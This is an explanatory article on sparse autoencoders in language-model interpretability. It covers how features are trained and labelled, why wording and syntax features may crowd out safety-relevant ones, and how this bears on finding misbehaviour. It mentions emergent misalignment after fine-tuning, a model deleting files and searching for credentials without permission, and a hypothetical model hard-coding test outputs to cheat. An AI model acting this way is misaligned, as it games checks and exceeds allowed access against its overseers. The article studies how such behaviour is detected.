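# Syntax and wording features in sparse autoencoders, and how they obscure safety-relevant behaviour

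## How a sparse autoencoder turns activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers attach to a larger one, usually a language model, to make the larger network's internal state easier to read. At each point in a text, the language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. The SAE rebuilds that list as a sum of a few components from a fixed set of thousands or millions. Each component is a feature (some papers say "latent"), and the full set is the dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can name, such as a bridge, a bug in a program or a sarcastic tone.

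*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI have since used SAEs to look for the causes of bad behaviour in their own models. How much they can find this way depends on what the features respond to.

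### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations that an SAE usually works on. In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the vector has 4,096 numbers. The layers also move information between positions, so the vector at one token contains a good deal of information about the text before it.

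Researchers have to choose which layer's activations to train the SAE on. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes an SAE at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often have more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their main explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, which is a particular mix of many neurons. Directions can overlap a little without much harm because only a few of the concepts appear in any one piece of text.

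They also tried training models without superposition, but individual neurons still had more than one meaning. A toy example shows why. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model gets A right and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings.

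Most SAE features do not closely match any single neuron. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation with the feature above 0.3.

### The equations

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give a typical current recipe. Let $x$ be the activation vector at one token. The encoder computes one score per feature:

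$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(s\,x - b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has a row for each feature, the two $b$ terms are offsets, $s$ is a fixed scale, and ReLU turns negative scores into zero. A selection rule then keeps the largest scores and sets the rest to zero. What remains is the sparse code $z(x)$, from which the decoder rebuilds the activations:

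$$z(x) = \mathrm{BatchTopK}_K\big(a(x)\big), \qquad \hat{y}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Each column $d_f$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is as long as $x$ itself. It is the direction of feature $f$ in activation space, and the number $z_f(x)$ is the feature's strength on this token. The second equation therefore amounts to a weighted sum of directions:

$$\hat{y}(x) = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_f z_f(x)\,d_f$$

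Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the squared reconstruction error small on average over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \hat{y}(x) - s\,x \rVert_2^2$$

A small extra penalty revives features that have stopped firing. Training uses no list of concepts, and no term in the loss refers to meaning.

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 21 of the Qwen model, with 65,536 features, 16 times the number of entries in the activation vector. On average, 128 features are active at once, or one in 512. Its two matrices hold more than 500 million weights, and it was trained on a billion tokens of text. The largest of the three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. It was still far from a complete account of the model. Templeton and colleagues reported that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance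 in the activations, and that about 65% of the features in the largest one never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

The number $K$ is the sparse budget. Early SAEs had no such number. They penalised the total strength of the features, which kept most of them at zero but also shrank the useful ones. A later design, TopK, kept exactly $K$ features on every token, regardless of how much information the token carried. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relaxed that rule. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK pools all the scores and keeps the $n \times K$ largest. With three tokens and $K = 2$, it keeps six scores, and four of them may belong to one token while the other two tokens get one each. At the scale used in *Beyond Token Scale*, a training step on 32,000 tokens keeps about 4.1 million scores out of 2.1 billion.

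So $K$ is the average number of active features per token, and a feature's score alone determines whether it is kept. Bussmann and colleagues found tokens with a single active feature and tokens with more than 80. The marker that opens a text, which carries almost no information, was among those with the fewest.

A token's code now depends on the other tokens in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch. A feature counts as active if its score exceeds the average, over many batches, of the smallest score kept in each batch. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this rule to every SAE in its experiments.

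### How a feature gets its label

The features of a newly trained SAE have no labels. Each feature is a row in one matrix and a column in another, and labelling it requires working out what makes it fire. Because an SAE has thousands or millions of features, another language model usually does this.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source version of the procedure. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and its SAE and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, 40 snippets of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked, and asked it for a short description of the pattern, which became the feature's label.

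The next stage tests the label on other snippets. A scoring model reads the label and judges either which snippets make the feature fire (the "detection" test) or whether the marked tokens in a snippet are the ones the feature fires on ("fuzzing"). Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive snippets per feature in their comparisons, so blind guessing would get about half right. Labelling a million features cost them about $200, and testing the labels cost more.

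As examples, they printed labels for features active on a randomly chosen sentence. One label, for feminine third-person pronouns and nouns "indicating female presence", scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, a vague one about nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, scored 0.68 and 0.56. These scores measure only how well a label predicts when its feature fires, so a feature for "she" easily scores high whether or not it is relevant to a researcher's question about the model.

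The choice of examples also affects the label. The common shortcut is to show the labelling model only the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this gives specific labels that fit the weaker activations badly, while sampling across the whole range can give labels too broad to be useful. They also expected their 32-token snippets to miss features that stay active over long passages. Instructions probably matter too. *Beyond Token Scale* uses 128-token passages and instructs the labelling model to look for a topic, style, intent or similar pattern, and not for a trigger word. The two procedures might well give the same feature different labels.

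Careful manual testing can reveal more about what a feature represents. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It fired on the same misspelling in two other programming languages but not in an English sentence, which ruled out a general typo detector. It also fired on division by zero in code with no misspelling, and they settled on the label "errors in code". Few features get this much attention. Even for well-studied features, the team found it hard to measure how reliably a feature fires when its supposed concept is present, as opposed to whether the concept is present when the feature fires.

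### Steering and ablation

A feature's label describes when the feature is active, but finding out what the feature does requires an intervention. In steering, researchers add or subtract a multiple of the feature's direction in the residual stream while the model writes, and see how the output changes. In a close variant, Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering too strongly produces gibberish, so experimenters usually cap the share of incoherent answers.

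Ablation removes a feature's contribution and measures how much less likely the original output becomes. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes "mean ablation", which replaces the activations' component along the feature's direction with its average over many prompts.

### The usual safety investigation

An investigation starts from a behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), examines an effect of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. After fine-tuning only on insecure code, or on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. The team defined such answers as those that show intent to harm or control humans, or that promote illegal or unethical acts. They then chose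 44 prompts that might elicit them and had another model grade the replies.

Next they compared feature activity with and without the behaviour by running the original and the fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts, averaging each feature's activity, and ranking all 2.1 million features by how much that average rose after fine-tuning. An investigator with only one model can instead compare feature activity on texts that show a behaviour or concept with activity on similar texts that do not. Anthropic used such pairs of texts to find features for deception, unsafe behaviour and other concepts on a prepared list.

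Nobody can read 2.1 million labels, or steer with every feature and grade the results, so the remaining steps use only the features at the top of the list. The OpenAI team kept 1,000 candidates and steered with each one. They then adjusted the steering strength for the promising ones so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent, and closely examined the final ten. Other investigators read the interpretations first and steer afterwards. For its tests on destructive actions by Claude Mythos Preview, such as deleting files without permission, Anthropic picked SAE features whose interpretations looked relevant.

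The strongest feature in the OpenAI study fires on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding that feature's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features had to do with sarcasm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) runs the same kind of steering test on open models such as Gemma 2 9B. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reverses the ranking, starting from the features whose activity fell most.

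The team notes that this was also a fairly easy case, because they knew the behaviour in advance, a grader could spot it without trouble, and the models differed only by a brief fine-tuning. Dupre la Tour and Mossing add that the features whose activity changes most do not necessarily cause the behaviour, so they rank features by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of each feature's effect on the output.

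Steering with a feature can also have the opposite effect to the one its label suggests. When Anthropic strongly amplified an "unsafe and risky code" feature in a session where Claude Mythos Preview had searched for login credentials, the model searched less and refused more.

Suppose an investigator is studying cheating on programming tasks, and in one transcript the model writes, "Wait, the tests still fail, so I'll just hard-code the expected output." A feature for the word "wait" may fire on that sentence, and so may features for the comma after it, a first-person verb in the future tense, software testing as a topic, and an offhand tone. A feature for cheating may also fire, if the dictionary has one. If the investigator compares transcripts with and without the cheating, any of these features could appear near the top of the resulting list.

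## What counts as a surface feature, and how common they are

In the cheating example, the features for "wait" and for the comma respond to the form of the text. A surface feature is one whose activity can be predicted by a rule about form alone, meaning words, punctuation, grammar or layout. Some researchers call such features "boring". Counting them requires applying this definition consistently to hundreds of features. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang and colleagues, September 2026) gives a procedure for doing so.

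### The test

The procedure starts from ten passages on which a feature fires strongly, each from a different document that played no part in training the SAE. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, acts as the judge. It sees neither the feature's strength on each passage nor the type of SAE, and it assigns one of three levels:

- Level 2 means that one semantic or functional concept is the best explanation for at least six of the ten passages.
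- Level 1 means that one rule about form explains at least eight of them on its own.
- Level 0 means that no reusable rule covers six.

A feature counts as high-level if it reaches level 2 and no single surface rule is enough to explain the pattern. The judge's instructions list the surface rules: exact tokens, fixed phrases, names, boilerplate, markup, punctuation, local syntax and the spelling of programming commands. Under the same instructions, a loose similarity of topic does not count as a concept.

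The condition about surface rules is needed because form and meaning usually go together. Passages that contain the word "forever" are mostly about things that last, so either the word or the concept could describe them. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe such a feature in an SAE for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states", yet the token that activates it most is always "forever". Another feature fires on "gu" at the start of words as unrelated as "guarana", "Gucci" and "Guillaume". Both would presumably fail the test. A third feature responds most to the word "lively", whether the text is about a debate, a piece of music or a town. Meng and colleagues treat it as a semantic abstraction, but under the rules of *Beyond Token Scale* it is a surface feature,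 because the exact word is a sufficient explanation.

The test also misses paraphrases on which the feature does not fire, because the judge sees only passages on which it does. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" that picked out English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. The feature apparently responds to an English phrase more than to the idea of a living room, a difference that ten English passages would not have revealed.

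The three levels also leave a small gap. If a surface rule covers six or seven passages and no concept fits, none of the descriptions applies. Such a feature wouldn't count as high-level anyway, so the gap doesn't change the share of high-level features, but anyone counting surface features would have to decide which level to put it in.

### How many features pass

Wang and colleagues applied the test to 1,000 features drawn at random from their token-level SAE on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and 172 of them passed, or 17.2%. With a sample of this size, the true share is probably between 15% and 20%, which would be roughly 10,000 to 13,000 of the 65,536 features. Another token-level design, which encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar codes, scored 16.8%. (Training on longer stretches of text about doubled the share.)

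The published pass rate doesn't show how many of the other 83% are syntax features. There is no breakdown of the 828 failures, and a feature can fail for reasons unrelated to form. Dead features, which never fire, fail automatically, but there were hardly any. Whenever the team checked during training, fewer than 0.025% of the features had been silent for the last ten million tokens. That is at most about 16 features in the whole dictionary, and less than one on average in a sample of 1,000. Nearly all of the failures must therefore be either surface features or incoherent ones, which fire on passages with no common rule that the judge can find.

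Incoherent features could well be the larger group. Before training a model to explain features, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random ones by hand. They came from a dictionary of about 262,000 features at layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, part of Gemma Scope 2, a collection of open SAEs from Google DeepMind. For 155 of the 200 (77.5%), the strongest examples had no sufficiently coherent pattern. The other 45 had one, but 22 of those had an inaccurate label, so filtering features by label can be unreliable.

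If the same share of the Qwen dictionary were incoherent, 77.5%, and 17.2% were high-level, only about 5% would be left for surface features. The two checks are too different to make this a usable estimate, since they used different models, dictionary sizes and types of judge. Their standards for coherence may also differ. Meng and colleagues' later automatic filter accepts punctuation and function words if their role is consistent, but in the earlier check by hand they described the failures as "semantically heterogeneous", and some comma features might fit that description. Still, the calculation shows that surface features could be either most of the dictionary or a small minority of it, even if 17.2% of features are high-level.

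Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use a different definition and get a different count again. They work out from the weights alone, without any text, which tokens a feature's direction makes more likely to come next. They call the feature "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings (the vectors that the model assigns to tokens), and if the effect is concentrated on few tokens. Averaged over the layers, about 24% of features qualify for Gemma 2 2B and 26% for Gemma 2 9B.

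One of the qualifying features promotes "your", "Your" and "yours", and another promotes "Ex", "ex" and "EX". If these features also fire on passages that share a single word, they would be surface features under the test in *Beyond Token Scale*. So two papers could describe the same feature in opposite ways even if they agreed on all the facts. The percentages also depend on the cut-offs. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median of a single reference layer, so at most half of that layer's features could pass.

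These token-like features affect the output. When Liu and Deng removed one from the computation, the score of its top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. For comparison features of the same size that fired at the same position, the median change was at most 0.13.

### Dense features

People also tend to dismiss dense features, which are those active on more than 10% of tokens. Density describes only how often a feature fires, so a dense feature may be a surface feature, a high-level one or one that nobody can explain. Some researchers have regarded dense features as an accident of training and tried to eliminate them with penalties.

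Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested that view on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the directions spanned by a layer 25 SAE's dense features from the model's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of non-dense features, dense features appeared as before. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense features. The activations themselves evidently contain something present on a large share of tokens, and an SAE that has to reconstruct those activations will learn it.

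Some of that content is about form. One class of dense features tracks how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Another responds to "meaningful words", which Sun and colleagues define as nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In early layers, whether a token belongs to this category predicts many of the dense features with an AUC of about 0.8. In the last layer, some dense features each raise or lower the probability of a large set of tokens, nearly all beginning with the same letter.

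This information would help a model predict the next token. For example, the length of the sentence so far helps predict a full stop. But the evidence for the position and word-class features is mainly correlational. The causal evidence is stronger for a pair of features that track uncertainty in the model's next-token prediction. Removing that pair changed the spread of the model's predictions, and freezing the step that rescales activations before the output eliminated most of the effect.

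Other dense features look incoherent until someone examines them one text at a time. Sun and colleagues found pairs of features that point in opposite directions and alternate over long passages. One pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with the most effective pairs moved the model's continuation towards the topic the feature had marked in that text. A judge found the result unclear in about 2% to 5% of cases when comparing it with examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when comparing it with examples from other texts.

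A feature like this would fail a test based on ten unrelated documents, because its meaning is local to each document. So the judge may sometimes call a feature "incoherent" because it was looking for the wrong kind of pattern. No one knows how often this happens. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of several sparse ones.

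### Boring relative to a question

Whether a feature is boring depends on what the researcher is studying, but whether a rule about form predicts it does not. A comma feature is useless to someone studying deception but useful to someone studying how a model parses lists. *Beyond Token Scale* counts names as surface rules, so a feature that fires only on the name of one company counts as a surface feature. It is still the first thing to look at if the model seems to treat that company unfairly.

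Layout and punctuation can matter even when the question is about something else. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to separate human text from ChatGPT-3.5 text. One feature that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation did this with an AUC of 0.82. This seemed odd, so they looked at how the texts ended. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about machine writing. An investigator who had deleted all punctuation features at the start would have lost this clue to the problem with the dataset.

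They found something similar in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A feature that fires on ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and when they checked, the feature was often right. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them. On those disputed sentences, this single feature did better than a classifier built from 128 features, and much better than one trained directly on the activations.

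Neither discovery strictly required an SAE. The ordinary classifier also flagged mislabelled sentences, and when the team ran it over a large body of text, it was most active on punctuation. So these cases are a reason to look at surface features before discarding them, but only a weak argument for using SAEs to find faults in data.

In both cases, the fault was in the data, but form can also matter because the model itself relies on it. One example is grammatical mood, which distinguishes commands from questions and statements. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, August 2026) reported that mood changes how reliably 16 language models refuse harmful requests, and that refusal depends partly on internal features for syntax. A syntax feature may therefore explain why a model refuses one request and accepts another with the same meaning.

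Most surface features probably have no bearing on most safety questions, and an investigator with 1,000 candidates to read has good reason to filter them out. But the investigator has to choose a rule such as "ignore punctuation" before anyone knows whether punctuation is part of the explanation.

### Three senses of crowding out

The usual complaint is that surface features crowd out useful ones. This can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

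An SAE has a fixed number of features, such as 65,536, and a feature for words that begin with "gu" takes up one of them. An SAE can also use several features for a single meaning if it splits that meaning up by grammatical context. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found an example in an SAE for the small open model Pythia-160M. One feature fires after "the", and another after possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in total, but only 7 times together. Yet their directions are similar (a cosine of 0.74, where 1 means identical), and adding either direction to the activations made the same word more likely.

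However, SAEs do not always lack room for more concepts. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had many inactive features, so it could have represented more concepts without losing any surface features. Something other than limited capacity must explain why those concepts were missing.

**Places in the sparse budget.** Features also compete for the $K$ places available on an average token. Wang and colleagues refer to this competition when they write that lexical and formatting details compete with meaning for "a limited sparse budget". Frequent features use the most places. A feature that is active on 30% of tokens uses 0.3 places per token on average, so twenty of them use six of the 128 places. A feature for a rare concept that fires on one token in 10,000 uses almost none of this budget, but it still needs a high enough score to get a place on that token.

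Zhang and Wang measured something close to this in more than 600 SAEs. For each input $x$, they computed a feature's share of the total activation, which they call its dominance:

$$\rho_f(x) = \frac{z_f(x)}{\sum_g z_g(x)}$$

In the median SAE, the ten most frequent features account for 7.8% of the activation on an input. Any ten of 128 equally strong features would have the same share, but it is notable that the same ten features have it on input after input. In some SAEs, their share is over 30%. Allowing fewer active features may increase it. Among SAEs for GPT-2 Small, fewer active features went with a larger share for the top ten in 17 of 18 comparisons.

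Dominant features are also somewhat harder to explain. Zhang and Wang gave a judge a feature's label and asked it to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. The judge got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small and was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs. The study shows that a few features take a steady share of the activation, but Zhang and Wang did not sort the dominant features into surface and high-level ones, so it is unclear how much of that share belongs to surface features.

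An investigator has time to examine only the features at the top of a ranked list. If the texts that show the behaviour differ in form from the texts that don't, surface features will take some of the top places. This happened with the ChatGPT dataset, where a punctuation feature was among the three whose average activity differed most between the two kinds of text. The share of surface features in the whole dictionary matters little here, because a few dozen can fill the top of a list if the comparison favours them.

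Each kind of crowding out needs a different repair. Suppose an investigator finds no feature for cheating in the transcript where the model hard-codes the expected output. If the feature is active but ranked 3,000th, a better filter or ranking will bring it up. If the dictionary has the feature but its score on the relevant sentence was too low to be kept, it will be missing from the sparse code. Sorting the active features differently won't recover it, but a larger budget might. If the SAE never learned the feature, the investigator has to train a different SAE.

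## Why training on single tokens favours surface features

SAEs readily learn surface features, even though their loss contains no term for form or meaning. The usual explanation, given with slight variations by Wang and colleagues and others, has three premises. First, most of a token's activation encodes the token itself, its position in the text and what is likely to come next. Second, features lower the loss by reducing squared error at each position, and every position counts equally. Third, only about $K$ features can be active per token. If these premises hold, features for strong local signals should displace those for a weak signal spread over a whole text, such as a propensity to cheat, at one token after another.

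### An example with a budget of two

Suppose that the activation at a token is the sum of three orthogonal components. The component for the token's identity has size 6, the one for grammar has size 4, and the one for a propensity has size 1. The dictionary has a feature for each, but $K = 2$. Because the components are orthogonal, the squared error is the sum of the squares of whatever the SAE leaves out:

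$$\lVert x - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 = \sum_{i\ \text{inactive}} s_i^2$$

Including the token's identity therefore reduces the error by 36 units, including grammar reduces it by 16, and including the propensity reduces it by 1. The best code omits the propensity and still explains 52 of the 53 units, or 98%, so the reconstruction looks excellent. If the next 500 tokens have the same make-up, the code omits the propensity from all of them.

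Pooling the budget over a batch changes this only a little. If one token in four has no grammar component, four tokens share eight places but have only seven large scores, so one of the four propensity scores takes the last place. The feature then fires on one token in four, even though the propensity is present on all four.

If the propensity had the same size on every token in the training data, the offset $b_{\text{out}}$ would reconstruct it, and the SAE would need no feature for it. The example therefore concerns a propensity that is present throughout some texts and absent from others.

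The example also exaggerates the pressure. With $K = 128$, a component only has to rank among roughly the top 128 on its token. SAEs with a sparsity penalty have a similar cut-off. Coding a component of size $s$ at strength $z$ adds $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$ to the loss, which is lowest at $z = s - \lambda/2$, so anything smaller than $\lambda/2$ stays at zero however often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues used $\lambda = 5$ and scaled the activations to a typical length of $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of entries in the vector. If $D$ were 4,096, the cut-off would be about 4% of that length. The propensity in the example has 14% of the vector's length and would easily pass, but that 14% is an assumption, and whether a real propensity loses its place depends on its actual size.

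### How often a feature fires

Training minimises the average loss over all tokens, so which features an SAE learns depends on how often each feature occurs as well as how much it reduces the loss on a single token. If a component of size $s$ occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, a feature for it can reduce the average loss by at most $p s^2$. For a word that makes up one token in 10,000 and has a component of size 6, the maximum reduction is 0.0036. For a propensity of size 1 that runs through 1% of all text, it is 0.01, almost three times as much. If the dictionary had room for only one of the two, learning the propensity would reduce the loss more.

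Squared error therefore favours words here only because the budget limits how many features can be active. On the tokens where the propensity is present, two larger components take both places, so the propensity's feature never provides its 0.01 reduction in error. With $K = 3$, the feature would also be active and would provide that reduction.

A formal model of how SAEs allocate their features points the same way. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a choice of how many features $n_i$ to spend on each concept $i$, so as to minimise

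$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on concept $i$ when it occurs. In the simplest case, every concept has size 1 and needs one feature. The best dictionary of $N$ features then covers the $N$ most frequent concepts. The model adds up losses as if each concept occurred alone, so it has no competition for places on a token. On those assumptions, a common propensity would be among the first things an SAE learned.

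There is good evidence that a concept's frequency in the training data affects whether it gets a feature. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) against their dictionaries. A name was more likely than not to have a feature once its frequency reached roughly one over the number of live features. By that rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. But they measured frequency by searching for the name, and a text search can't count how often a propensity affects behaviour.

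Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with an average of 20 active at a time, to test whether SAEs could recover them. They gave each of four SAE designs 3,200 features and a budget of 20 active features. When the directions differed widely in frequency, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

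Frequency cannot be the only obstacle, because BatchTopK did even worse when all directions were equally common. It recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The sizes for every direction came from the same distribution, so the experiment does not test whether strong signals are recovered at the expense of weak ones.

Sparse autoencoders also learn rare features more slowly. For an isolated feature, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) derives an average decoder update proportional to how often the feature fires. If two features have the same error in direction, the average update for one that fires on one token in 10,000 is a hundredth the size of the update for one that fires on one token in 100. This slows the learning of features for rare words as much as those for rare concepts.

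### What a token's activation contains

The premise about what activations contain has the weakest support. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) offer the intuition that a large part of each token's vector has to record the token's position and help predict the next token. That is plausible for a network trained to predict the next token, but such networks also compute things that have no bearing on it.

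In March 2026, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, gave an account of how this happens. They call a feature useless at a position if an optimal predictor of the next token could do without it. For any position and layer, they split the training gradient into three parts:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

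The direct part comes from predicting the next token. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use information from this position through attention. For example, information that a bracket is open may not help predict the next token but may help predict a token twenty positions later. The shared part arises because the model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at some positions also runs at others where it isn't.

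They tested this on a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that did not affect the next legal moves, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two influences were positive. The model still represented those squares, but less reliably than the relevant ones.

They then trained tiny language models on children's stories. Blocking the pre-cached gradient raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but simple classifiers could still read parts of speech and grammatical relations from the activations about as well as before. Simple syntax evidently helps predict the next token enough that the model learns it without that gradient. The model's representation of a token's position in the original story, however, did depend on pre-caching.

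Despite the paper's title, the "boring" features are mostly not the seemingly useless ones. Grammar is represented on each token because it is useful there, which supports the premise. However, Rofin and colleagues did not measure how much of the activation grammar takes up or test anything like a propensity, and the story models were very small. In Gemma 2 2B, they compared each SAE feature's effect on later tokens with its effect on the next one. The features at both extremes were related to code and formal structure unusually often.

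Some evidence seems to contradict the premise. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, a mixture of the activations of 500 earlier tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. If so much carries over from the context, a token's activation can hardly be mostly about that token.

The 80% figure needs some discounting, because even 500 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space would capture about 22% of any vector on average. What carries over may also be position, language or layout rather than meaning. The figure is also much lower under a stricter measure, the share of variance explained. Lubana and colleagues trained a new kind of SAE that predicts part of each activation from the context and codes the rest sparsely. The predictable part had 74% to 80% of the activation's size but explained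 only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the remainder explained 64% to 66%. An SAE's offset already accounts for the average activation, so variance is closer to what the features have to explain. Most of that variance is specific to the token, although the new information at a token can be a new idea as well as a new word.

### A rival explanation

The trouble may lie in how SAEs score features rather than in what the loss rewards. A feature's score is essentially an inner product,

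$$\langle w_i, x \rangle = \lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert x \rVert \cos(w_i, x)$$

so it grows with the length of the activation vector as well as with the match in direction. Most current language models rescale the vector before each layer reads it, which removes most of the information about length. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, swapped either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens in Qwen3-8B. Swapping directions disturbed the model's predictions 219 times as much.

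They then trained SAEs that score mainly by direction and compared them with standard ones. Both kinds explained 77% of the variance. On eight classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language, the best single feature was right 81% of the time for the direction-based SAEs and 67% for the standard ones. The standard SAEs had learned other features instead, which fired 22 times as much on the longest quarter of vectors as on the shortest. Reweighting the loss so that long and short vectors influenced training equally barely narrowed the gap.

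This supports the idea that some features crowd out others, but here the features that take the places are for long vectors, not for words. Such features need not follow any rule about form, so a judge might well class them as incoherent. With the new score, the share of interpretable features also stayed at about 20%, and the old score did slightly better on sentiment. Naihin and Stambler did not count surface features, so their result adds a cause of crowding out but does not show that the usual explanation is wrong.

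### Abstract features from token-level training

SAEs trained on single tokens do learn abstract features, which is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the argument. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested their Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It was the most active feature on average in every language. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

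Another feature fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fired on a function called "bar" when "bar" added numbers or called another function that did, but not when it multiplied them. When the team forced this feature on while Claude 3 Sonnet was evaluating a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3. A rule about words or punctuation would not predict all of this behaviour.

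Templeton and colleagues chose these examples because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how common such features are. They do show that sparse autoencoders can learn abstract features. Whether a function adds or multiplies determines the next token when the program prints its result, so representing this strongly at that point helps the model predict the token. Abstract signals can therefore be strong, and the argument that single-token training favours surface features applies only to weak ones.

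Surface features can still activate strongly alongside abstract ones. Templeton and colleagues looked at the prompt 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels'. Apart from features for the start of the text, the feature with the highest average activation responds to a wish to be alone. The next two respond to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone".

### The model or the statistics of text

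If word features come mainly from the text, SAEs should find them even in a language model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model label the features and test the labels.

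In many settings, and especially in the larger models, the labels for SAE features from random networks scored about as well as those for trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network evidently preserves enough information about each token's identity for an SAE to find features with accurate labels.

The features themselves were different. To measure this, Heap and colleagues computed how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens in its strongest examples:

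$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

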